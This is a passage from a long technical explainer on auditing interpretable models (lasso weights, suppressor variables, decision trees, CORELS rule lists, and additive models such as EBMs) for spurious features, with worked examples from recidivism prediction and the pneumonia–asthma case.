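The lasso can mislead in a different way. An auditor who sees a large weight on the supplier's name, deletes that input and retrains may find that the code now carries the whole weight. *Random lasso* (2011) points out that the lasso should be expected to pick different members of a correlated group on different samples, so pooling the selections recovers most of the group. An auditor with one dataset can imitate this by refitting the model on random subsets. Zou and Hastie's solution, the elastic net, combines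 the lasso and ridge penalties so that correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. Each input's weight may still be small, so it helps to add up the weights of near-copies before ranking the inputs.

### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can also have a large weight without being related to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) analysed this problem in brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists were training classifiers to tell which of two tasks a person was doing, and treating large weights as evidence that the corresponding brain regions were involved, which could lead a surgeon who relied on those weights to cut in the wrong place.

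Suppose one sensor picks up the brain signal $s$ plus interference $d$ from the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

On its own, the second sensor is useless for predicting $s$. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$ exactly, so the best linear model gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, and a ranking by absolute value ranks them equally. An input like $x_2$, which is informative only in combination with $x_1$, is called a suppressor variable. For example, if the first sensor reads 5 and the heartbeat accounts for 4 of that, the signal must be 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) classes this as collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once we hold their common effect fixed.

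*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the marker doctors measure has a different baseline in each sex. Suppose the baseline is 10 units higher in men and the disease adds 5. An accurate model must subtract 10 units for men, so sex gets a large weight. A doctor might conclude from this weight that the disease is rarer in men. An auditor might delete sex as a spurious feature, and the model would then rate healthy men as more likely to be ill than women with the disease.

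In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative input. Some of that weight is due to scale, because the suppressor varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation reduces the suppressor's weight to about 43% of the informative input's, which is still large for an input with no relation to the label.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 inputs, in which a single source of interference was six times as strong as the signal. The correlation between the weights of a logistic regression and the true map of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the absolute-value penalty and 0.76 with the squared one. All three models gave large weights to a corner of the map that contained no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

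Their remedy is to compute the covariance of each input with the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For the heartbeat sensor, this is the covariance of $d$ with $s$, which is zero. In the simulations, maps made this way correlated with the truth at 0.96 to 0.99, though the data were linear by design, as the method requires. An input can vary with the output without affecting it, so the covariances don't replace the weights, and an auditor learns most from comparing the two.

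| Weight | Covariance with the output | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model relies on an input related to the label |
| Large | Near zero | The input is a suppressor |
| Near zero | Large | The input overlaps with others that the model uses |

Neither number separates core features from spurious ones. The source tag and the cue would both be in the first row.

Many post-hoc explanation methods also highlight suppressors. Wilming and colleagues applied such methods to logistic regressions trained on small synthetic images, and used the AUC to score how well each method ranked pixels related to the label above the rest. LIME scored about 0.6 even when the signal was strong, and so did permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures how much accuracy drops. The covariance method was close to perfect. An explanation meant to identify inputs that affect the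 predictions should include suppressors, so the low scores are failures only if an explanation is supposed to identify inputs related to the label. Wilming and colleagues accept that a suppressor influences the model, but they think readers will mistake it for a sign of the disease.

Heat maps of images seem to have a bigger problem than suppression, because they can highlight a feature that didn't help the model in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to distinguish cats from dogs. The training images had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats for the first group, on half of each for the second, and on none for the third. The first group learned to use the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet five heat-map methods highlighted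 the watermark almost as strongly for the other two groups. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, whereas the weights of a logistic regression at least depend on what the model learned.

A suppressor can still cause errors after a distribution shift. If a new hospital's test kit already corrects the marker for sex, the model will subtract the sex difference a second time. Sex is then a spurious feature, even though it was never related to the disease, because it improves predictions on the training data but makes them worse at the new hospital.

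### Signs that flip

Leaving an input out of the model can reverse the sign of another input's coefficient. Suppose two hospitals record whether each patient has a fever and whether the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

| Patients with pneumonia | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| Hospital B | 100 of 700 (14%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Both | 220 of 900 (24%) | 370 of 900 (41%) |

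At each of two hospitals, a fever multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.5. A logistic regression that includes the hospital as an input gives fever a coefficient of 0.41. Without the hospital, the coefficient is −0.77, because most of the patients with a fever come from the hospital where pneumonia is rare. At a third hospital where fever also raises the odds, this model would wrongly predict that fever lowers them. The negative sign is a clue that patients with and without a fever differ in something missing from the inputs, so an auditor who sees it shouldn't just delete fever, which is a useful symptom.

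Adding an input can also flip a weight's sign. In the wage data, older workers earn more, but age has a negative weight in the full model. The tutorial explains that the weight applies with all other inputs held constant. But in all five rows that the tutorial prints, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages for the whole survey match this almost exactly, so almost no worker can get a year older without gaining a year of education or experience. If education stays the same, an extra year adds 0.035 to the prediction for experience and subtracts 0.031 for age, which raises predicted pay by about 1%.

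Individual weights are also unstable when inputs overlap this much. Across scikit-learn's refits of the model on 25 subsets of the data, the weights on age and experience had opposite signs, but which one was positive varied. After age was removed from the model, the weight on experience varied much less.

### Rare inputs and combinations

Weights on rare inputs are also unstable because they are estimated from few examples. Suppose a word appears in 5 of 10,000 stories, half of which are about sport, and 4 of those 5 are about sport. If the word is the only input, coded as present or absent, its coefficient is about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 3.6. If it appeared in 500 stories, 400 of them about sport, the coefficient would be almost the same, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 1.7. If all 5 of the original stories were about sport, fitting the model without a penalty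 would push the coefficient towards infinity.

One solution is to drop rare inputs. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a fake-news dataset, discards terms that appear in fewer than five articles. A penalty on large weights also keeps the weights of rare inputs small, because fitting five articles better reduces the loss only slightly. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation shrinks them further. These steps make the ranking more reliable, but they can hide a spurious feature that is rare and decisive. A billing code that reveals the diagnosis of five patients will rank low, although it determines the prediction for those five.

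A logistic regression can miss a spurious feature if the feature predicts the label only in combination with another. Suppose one hospital puts red stickers on the scans of pneumonia patients and blue ones on the rest, and a second hospital does the opposite. If both hospitals are the same size and half the patients at each have pneumonia, neither the hospital nor the colour predicts pneumonia on its own. A logistic regression with these two inputs gives both a weight of zero. A neural network could learn the combination and classify every scan correctly.

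Poor accuracy can reveal that a logistic regression has missed an interaction between inputs. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to simulated data in which two inputs had a strong joint effect. Its errors were large even on the training data, while a more flexible model did well. But if the logistic regression scores well using other inputs, its accuracy won't reveal the missed interaction. The auditor can add products of inputs to the model, and one product would be enough in the sticker example, but 1,000 inputs would give 499,500 pairs to consider.

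### Do shortcuts take the largest weights?

*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) proposes finding spurious features from the weights alone, without knowledge of the field. It argues that shortcuts are simple, linear relations, while real causes of human behaviour combine in more complicated ways. A linear model can use only the simple relations, so shortcuts should get disproportionately large weights. The method trains a logistic regression, flags every input whose absolute weight is more than twice the average, and removes those inputs before training a neural network.

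In census data used to predict income, the method flagged capital gains, whose weight of 23.63 exceeded the threshold of 8.71. The original network changed its prediction for every low earner to whom Rodriguez-Alvarez assigned a large fictitious capital gain. The network trained without capital gains necessarily never did, because it didn't receive that input. Changing marital status to "husband" altered 7.66% of this second network's predictions, compared with 21.18% of the original's.

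None of this shows that capital gains are spurious. They are a kind of income, so they may well predict high income wherever someone uses the classifier. A model that relies on a core feature will also change its prediction if someone falsifies that feature. The threshold is also a problem because the paper doesn't state how the inputs were scaled. Measuring gains in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply an unpenalised coefficient by 1,000.

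The rule works badly on the source tag, even with every input on the same scale. With only the tag (4.6) and the core cue (1.4), the threshold is 6.0 and the rule flags nothing. It can never flag anything when there are only two inputs, because the threshold is then the sum of their weights, which neither weight can exceed. If we add eight irrelevant inputs with weights of zero, the threshold falls to 1.2 and the rule flags both the tag and the cue. If we instead split the tag into ten copies with weights of 0.46 each, the threshold is about 1.1, so the rule deletes the cue and keeps all ten copies.

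Correlated inputs may also explain a result that Rodriguez-Alvarez presents as a failure of the lasso. With this absolute-value penalty, the model dropped education and hours worked and relied on "husband" alone. That input carries information about sex, marriage and probably age, so a penalty strong enough to leave only one input could easily leave that one.

Verma's audit of a text classifier is a counterexample. After removing the obvious leaks, Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights and retrained. The F1 score fell only from 0.981 to 0.926, because the two groups of publishers differed in house style throughout. Many of the largest weights, including those on "said" and "video", reflected this difference, so someone reading the top of the list would have recognised the problem. But most of the information was in smaller weights, which a rule that removed only the outliers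 would have missed.

The claim holds when the shortcut is a single common input without close copies, has its effect independently of other inputs, and predicts the training label better than the core features do. The source tag and many leaks meet all these conditions, so it makes sense to look at the largest weights first, but someone who knows the field still has to decide whether the model should rely on those inputs.

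### Predictions and causes

A coefficient of −0.5 on a condition means only that, when two patients match on every other input, this model gives the one with the condition 0.61 times the other's odds of dying. The number may change if the developer adds an input, strengthens the penalty or collects a new sample. It also describes the model, which may describe the patients poorly. Molnar and colleagues warn that most interpretation methods describe a model and not the process that generated the data, although analysts often want to know about the process.

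Even a model that predicts well doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened. In the wage data, education may partly stand in for ability, since able people tend to stay in school longer. According to scikit-learn's documentation, an employer who only wants to predict performance can use education anyway, but a government that subsidises degrees because of the coefficient may raise wages less than it expects. Similarly, it would be dangerous to treat asthma patients less aggressively because the pneumonia model gave them a low risk.

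## What decision trees and rule lists reveal and hide

A decision tree can use combinations of inputs that a logistic regression misses, without anyone listing them in advance. It also leaves out most inputs, which keeps it short enough to read. But it often omits an input only because it already contains a similar one, so an auditor can't assume that a missing input is harmless.

### How a tree grows

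At each step, greedy training picks the test that best separates the labels. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, depends on the share $p$ of its cases that are positive:

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

It is 0 when every case has the same label and 0.5 when half are positive.

Suppose a group has 50 positive and 50 negative cases, which gives it an impurity of 0.5. Feature A splits it into a group with 45 positives and 5 negatives and another with 5 positives and 45 negatives. Each new group has an impurity of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so A reduces the impurity by 0.32. Feature B splits the cases 44/6 and 6/44, which reduces it by 0.289. The procedure therefore chooses A. It then repeats the search inside each new group until the groups are too small or no test reduces the impurity enough.

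Measuring impurity can identify informative tests that counting errors would miss, though counting errors may seem more natural. Therneau and Atkinson (2019) give an example in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, a guide to a free program for growing trees. If 80% of cases are positive, a test might separate a group that is 54% positive from one that is entirely positive. The test is very informative, but the number of errors stays the same because both groups still have a positive majority.

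### Inputs that the tree leaves out

Suppose B is nearly a copy of A and differs from A in only one positive and one negative case. After the tree splits on A, splitting on B would reduce the impurity of each group by only 0.0004. B will not appear in the tree, even though B alone predicts the label correctly 88% of the time.

B can disappear from the tree even if it adds information. If A and B make their mistakes independently, a logistic regression gives them coefficients of about 4.4 and 4.0 (with each input coded as 0 or 1), so an auditor sees both. In the tree, splitting on B after A changes no predictions, because about 55% of the cases where A points to a positive label and B to a negative one are positive, so pruning removes that split.

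As with the lasso, if we delete A and retrain, the new tree will test B instead. Its accuracy will fall only from 90% to 88%.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) give a real example of such a replacement in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, builds rule lists, chains of if-then rules where the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. They used it to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. One list predicted a weapon if the officer had seen a suspicious object or if the stop was in the transit system. When the researchers removed the location inputs, the new list instead tested whether the stop was outdoors. That input had also been available for the first list, and it probably overlaps with location because many transit stops are indoors.

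Therneau and Atkinson's program, rpart, helps auditors find hidden substitutes for the inputs a tree uses. For each test in the tree, it lists surrogate splits, which are tests of other inputs that sort the cases in nearly the same way. The program uses them when the main input is missing, and they are unrelated to surrogate models. One tree, built from data on 146 men with prostate cancer, predicts whether the disease will progress after surgery. It first tests the tumour's grade. The Gleason score, another grading of the tumour, appears nowhere in the tree, but a test of it sends 126 of the 146 patients the same way as the first test. Sending everyone to the larger group would match the first test for 85. The program counts surrogates when it ranks inputs by importance, and the Gleason score ranks third of six.

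The program also lists competitors, the inputs that would have reduced impurity most if the chosen one had been unavailable. The DNA pattern of the tumour reduces impurity about three-quarters as much as the grade does, but it sends only 64% of patients the same way as the grade. So if the grade were spurious, the Gleason score would probably bring the same problem back, while the DNA pattern might be an independent source of information. Each surrogate split uses a single input, so surrogate splits can't show that ten weak inputs together reproduce a deleted one, as the words that make up a writing style might.

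### Reading a path as a rule

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule whose conditions are joined by "and". One path in the prostate tree covers patients with a high tumour grade and between 13.2% and 17.9% of tumour cells in a certain growth stage. The disease progressed in 20 of these 23 patients. Among high-grade patients with more than 17.9% of cells in that stage, it progressed in only 8 of 22. A logistic regression with one coefficient for this input can't represent a risk that rises and then falls, but the tree shows the reversal, so a doctor can question it.

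The doctor would be right to do so. The full tree makes 30 errors on the 146 patients used to train it. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the patients and tests on the rest, it makes 53 errors. Predicting no progression for everyone would make 54. An auditor should compare a tree's cross-validated errors with a baseline like this before trying to explain any of its splits.

Trees are most useful when a spurious feature matters only in a subgroup. Suppose half of the 800 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and a certain billing code appears in the records of half the sick patients and half the healthy ones. At a second hospital with 200 patients, half of them sick, clerks enter the code after the diagnosis, so 90 of the 100 sick patients have it, compared with 10 of the 100 healthy ones. A logistic regression on the hospital and the code gives the code a coefficient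 of 0.65, which looks like a modest effect at both hospitals. A tree that tests both inputs has a leaf for patients with the code at the second hospital, 90% of whom are sick, which makes the leakage much easier to recognise.

An input that appears in only one branch of a decision tree may matter in the others too. Strobl, Malley and Tutz (2009), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, point out that even if an input has the same effect everywhere, chance differences make it very unlikely that a tree will test it at the same cutoff in every branch. An auditor who finds a suspicious input in one branch should therefore check its relation to the label in the others.

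The usual greedy training can also miss a combination entirely. In the earlier example of two hospitals that used red and blue stickers in opposite ways, neither the hospital nor the colour reduces impurity on its own, so a greedy procedure would not favour splitting on either first. If it happened to split on the hospital, the colour would then separate the labels perfectly. When a tree does find a combination, an analyst can add it to a logistic regression instead of trying every pair of inputs. *Predictive model of multiple emergency department visits among adults* describes doing this by treating the leaf each person falls into as an extra input.

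A deep decision tree may be hard to follow because it has many leaves, not because of the depth itself. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, and so the number of paths to read. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish et al., 2025) cites a study in which users rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. One possible reason is that a deep tree with few leaves resembles a rule list, in which each test gives some of the cases their final prediction.

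### Small changes in the data

A slight change in the training data can change a tree completely. If clerks recorded A wrongly for two positive and two negative cases in the first example, A would split the cases 43/7 and 7/43, and the tree would start with B. Every later test depends on the groups that the first one creates, so the later tests might change too.

Strobl, Malley and Tutz illustrate decision trees with artificial data on 200 teenagers. Their tree predicts whether a teenager intends to smoke. It first tests whether the teenager's friends smoke and, if they do, whether the teenager drank alcohol more than once in the past month. Strobl and colleagues grew four more trees on bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original data and are the same size. All four trees tested friends' smoking first, and one tested nothing else. Only one tested alcohol use, with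 a different cutoff from the original tree, and some tested age or lying to parents.

As with the lasso, an auditor can refit the tree on many such samples and count how often each input appears. An input that appears in nearly every tree reflects a strong pattern in the data, which may still be spurious. An input that sometimes replaces it may be a substitute that the original tree left out.

### Provably optimal trees and lists

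Rudin complains that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When a greedy tree does badly, nobody can tell whether a better small tree exists. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) settles this by finding the tree that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

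With 20 yes-or-no inputs and at most four tests in a row, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees. The program uses bounds to avoid examining most of them. In the first example, a tree that tests only A misclassifies 10% of cases and has two leaves, so its penalized error (the error rate plus 0.01 per leaf) is 0.12. A tree with 12 or more leaves has a penalized error of at least 0.12 even if it classifies every case correctly, so the program can ignore all trees that large. For each group of cases, the program also tracks the lowest penalized error found so far and a lower bound that no tree can beat. It discards all trees that start with a given input if their lower bound is higher than a penalized error already achieved by starting with another input.

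CORELS uses a similar bound for rule lists. Later rules can't correct errors made by earlier ones, so the errors made by the first few rules, plus the penalty for their number, set a minimum loss for every list that begins with them. If that minimum exceeds the loss of the best complete list found so far, the program discards all those lists at once. For the recidivism data discussed below, Angelino and colleagues estimate that CORELS takes 36 seconds, while checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years.

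According to Babbar and colleagues, earlier comparisons found that optimal trees were on average one or two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) confirms that optimal trees are smaller and more accurate on average, and finds no evidence that they fit chance patterns more often. Their main drawback is that they take longer to train, as Billa and colleagues also found. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT algorithm shortens training by searching exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a bad choice affects fewer cases. It is over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods and loses almost no accuracy.

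An optimal tree comes with a proof that no other tree built from the same inputs and cutoffs has a lower sum of training error and size penalty. The proof doesn't cover new data, and an optimal tree can still hide substitutes, as the one in the first example does by testing A and omitting B. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) even suggests speeding up the search by eliminating inputs highly correlated with others. The size penalty also hides rare spurious features. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases. With their setting of 0.005 and about 6,200 training records, a rule that decides fewer than 31 people's predictions can't appear, however misleading its input.

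A better way to find hidden substitutes is to list all the trees whose objective value is close to the best. These trees form the Rashomon set. In the first example, a tree that tests only B has an objective value of 0.14, so a margin of 0.02 is enough to include it. An auditor can then search the set for trees that avoid a suspicious input. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an exact method for listing these trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a recent method that lists them from best to worst, so users can stop once they have enough.

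Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present a much faster approximation in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. For each possible test, their program quickly builds a good tree below it and drops the test if the resulting tree scores worse than the set allows. This can discard a test that would have qualified with a better tree below it, but in their experiments the program usually recovered almost the whole set. They also report that growing trees on bootstrap samples misses many members, so the bootstrap check is weaker than it looks.

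The Rashomon set still depends on the training data. In the sports and business example, a tree that used only the core cue would fall far outside any reasonable margin for the set, even though it would perform better in deployment.

### A three-rule list for predicting arrests

Rudin's best-known example of a readable model is a rule list that CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

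1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A judge can apply it without a calculator, check the defendant's age and record, and see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge and how long ago the earlier offences took place. She can also object to the rules themselves, since they predict arrest for a man of 20 with no record, but not for a man of 21 or a woman of 20 with the same record.

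Other results from the same data would support her objection. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as inputs, CORELS found a list with similar accuracy. It predicts arrest for people with more than three priors and for those under 25 with two or three, so it predicts no arrest for the man of 20. Because this list doesn't include the first rule, accuracy can't justify that rule.

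The rules also vary with the sample. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. They used slightly different age groups from those in Rudin's list. About seven runs produced a list of three rules. The others added a fourth, which predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors, so the prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors depended on which records were left out.

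In these tests the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, so both were wrong about roughly a third of the defendants. The gap between them was much smaller than the variation between the ten test sets. Random forests and the other methods the researchers tried did no better, and Dressel and Farid later reached similar accuracy with a logistic regression on age and prior convictions. This is good evidence that COMPAS's extra inputs added little in Broward County, but the comparison somewhat favours the lists. CORELS trained on records from the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS in advance. The CORELS researchers also reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no by counting medium and high scores as predictions of arrest, so the comparison doesn't measure how well COMPAS ranks people within those groups.

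When the researchers included race among the inputs, none of the optimal lists used it. Taking this as proof that race made no difference would be the mistake described earlier. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants much more often than for white defendants.

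The list also can't show whether the arrest data are biased. The label records whether prosecutors charged someone with a new crime, not whether the person committed one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records would show 200 new offenders in the first and 100 in the second. The same difference in policing affects the count of prior offences. People who have each committed eight crimes would have an average of four on record in the first neighbourhood, enough to meet the third rule, but two in the second.

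Testing the list on held-out records would not reveal this, because the same policing produced their labels. The number of recorded priors is a core feature for predicting arrests if policing stays the same. It is less reliable for a judge who wants to know whether someone will commit another crime, because it partly measures where the police were looking.

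## Additive models and the pneumonia data

Hospital records can mislead in much the same way as arrest records, because a patient's survival depends partly on how the hospital treated them. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One of their models associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. Twenty years later, a more flexible interpretable model showed the same pattern in the same records, along with similar patterns that the original researchers had missed.

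### The asthma rule

The project's main dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. One of the eight was a set of if-then rules found by a search program. A rule might, for example, predict survival for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood.

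*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the team tuned this program. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients the program labelled low-risk to die. When the researchers weighted a death in this group 30 times as heavily as a survivor labelled high-risk, the program labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

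*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that the program also learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention this rule, so the story depends on the later account by Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project. He attributes the rule to hospitals usually sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than the average patient.

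Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, compared with 12% of other patients, but 20% of the asthma patients would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records will correctly learn that 5% of asthma patients die. If doctors then use it to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will be among the first sent home, and their risk of death will quadruple. Testing the model on held-out records won't reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care.

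The data covered only hospital patients, so the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Both early papers stated this assumption, which fails here. Cooper and colleagues noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical.

Including patients treated at home solves only part of the problem. The project's second dataset included them, and *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to train a neural network that recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. But 132 of those 394 had been in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have done at home.

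Asthma is therefore a spurious feature if the model is used to decide who goes to hospital. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict what happens to patients under usual care.

### Why the team rejected the neural networks

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had found. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might recommend sending them home. The 1997 paper had already noted that it is difficult to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

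The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number.

Choosing an interpretable model for safety may have sacrificed less accuracy than people often say. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. These figures match the 2005 study of the second dataset, where the models predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The logistic regression in that study had an AUC of 0.83 when the researchers trained it on 800 or 1,200 patients, but only 0.77 with all 1,601. The researchers suggest that the way they selected its inputs may have caused the drop. A set of 35 rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network.

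The differences were even smaller on the main dataset. When the researchers set each of the eight models to predict survival for the same share of patients, the death rates among the predicted survivors differed by less than one percentage point. So the team probably gave up much less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

### Curves instead of coefficients

An additive model replaces each term of a logistic regression with a curve:

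$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k).$$

To make a prediction, a person looks up each of the patient's values on the matching curve and adds the results to the constant $b_0$. Developers usually shift each curve to average zero over the training data, so a positive result raises the patient's predicted risk and a negative one lowers it.

In the 2015 pneumonia model, a patient at the average risk of about 10% has a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

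A plain additive model can't represent combinations of inputs. In the earlier example of two hospitals that used red and blue stickers in opposite ways, the curves for hospital and colour would both be flat. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A GA²M is a generalized additive model (GAM) that also includes terms for pairs of inputs. A reader can view each pair's term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution to risk. One heat map in the pneumonia model shows that cancer raises the risk most for the youngest adults. A pair can matter as much as either of its inputs. In an example from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), two inputs contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and their pair contributes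 0.25. The total of 0.02 gives a probability of 50.5%, but without the pair it would be 44%.

One way to fit the curves is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which uses boosted trees. These normally produce a black box, but the EBM avoids this by letting each tree test only one input. Training starts by predicting the average risk for every patient. The program then grows a small tree that uses age alone to predict the remaining errors. The tree might split at 70, because older patients died more often than average. The program adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, does the same for the next input, and keeps cycling through all the inputs. The many trees for age depend only on age, so they add up to a single curve made of small steps.

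To add pairs of inputs, the program freezes these curves, ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and fits the best few. This search would find the sticker combination, which greedy tree training can miss. It would still miss a pattern that involves three inputs together.

The curves from a single fit can have bumps that are due to chance, so Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the variation between the 100 fits to compute error bars for each curve.

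### The same records in 2015

Caruana and colleagues used the original 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and training-test split. They also trained models to predict which patients a large hospital would readmit within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs, 195,901 training patients and 100,823 test patients. The table shows each model's AUC on the test patients; LogitBoost is a boosting method.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
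|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and came within 0.0002 of LogitBoost on readmission, though results on other datasets are more mixed. Most of its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, and the GA²M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers gave it the same ranges. The table doesn't include a neural network, so we can't tell from it whether the GA²M would have matched the networks the project rejected. Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead over logistic regression on these records at about 0.02, slightly more than the GA²M's lead of 0.014.

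The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not flagged. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier or more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it. They recommend investigating before anyone edits the terms.

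The heart rate curve revealed that the database had stored every normal heart rate as zero. The curve had high values for very slow and very fast heartbeats, but 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. If a hospital's software supplied a patient's true rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve with no data behind it.

Caruana and colleagues describe this as a surprising discovery, but a footnote in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, had already stated that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Still, the curve showed a later reader a fact that was easy to forget. The footnote also affects how to interpret the other curves. In the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues found a low risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero, and suggested that doctors don't order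 the test for people who look healthy. But some of those zeros were normal test results, so the curve can't show how much of the low risk comes from doctors' decisions not to test.

The readmission model is much harder to audit because it has more than 4,000 terms. Instead of reading them all, Caruana and colleagues examined three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For one high-risk patient, these included the term for 19 hospital stays in the past year. This method explains individual predictions well, but an auditor who used it would miss a spurious term that mattered only to other patients.

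### Editing a curve

An auditor can repair an additive model without retraining it. Deleting the asthma curve sets its contribution to zero for everyone. Since the curve averages zero over the training patients, this leaves the average score unchanged but raises the scores of asthma patients. The auditor can also redraw the curve so that asthma increases the predicted risk. Changing a coefficient in a logistic regression has the same effect, but with a curve the auditor can also correct only part of an input's range. For example, the pneumonia model's predicted risk falls after age 100, probably because there were very few patients that old, and an auditor can flatten that part of the curve.

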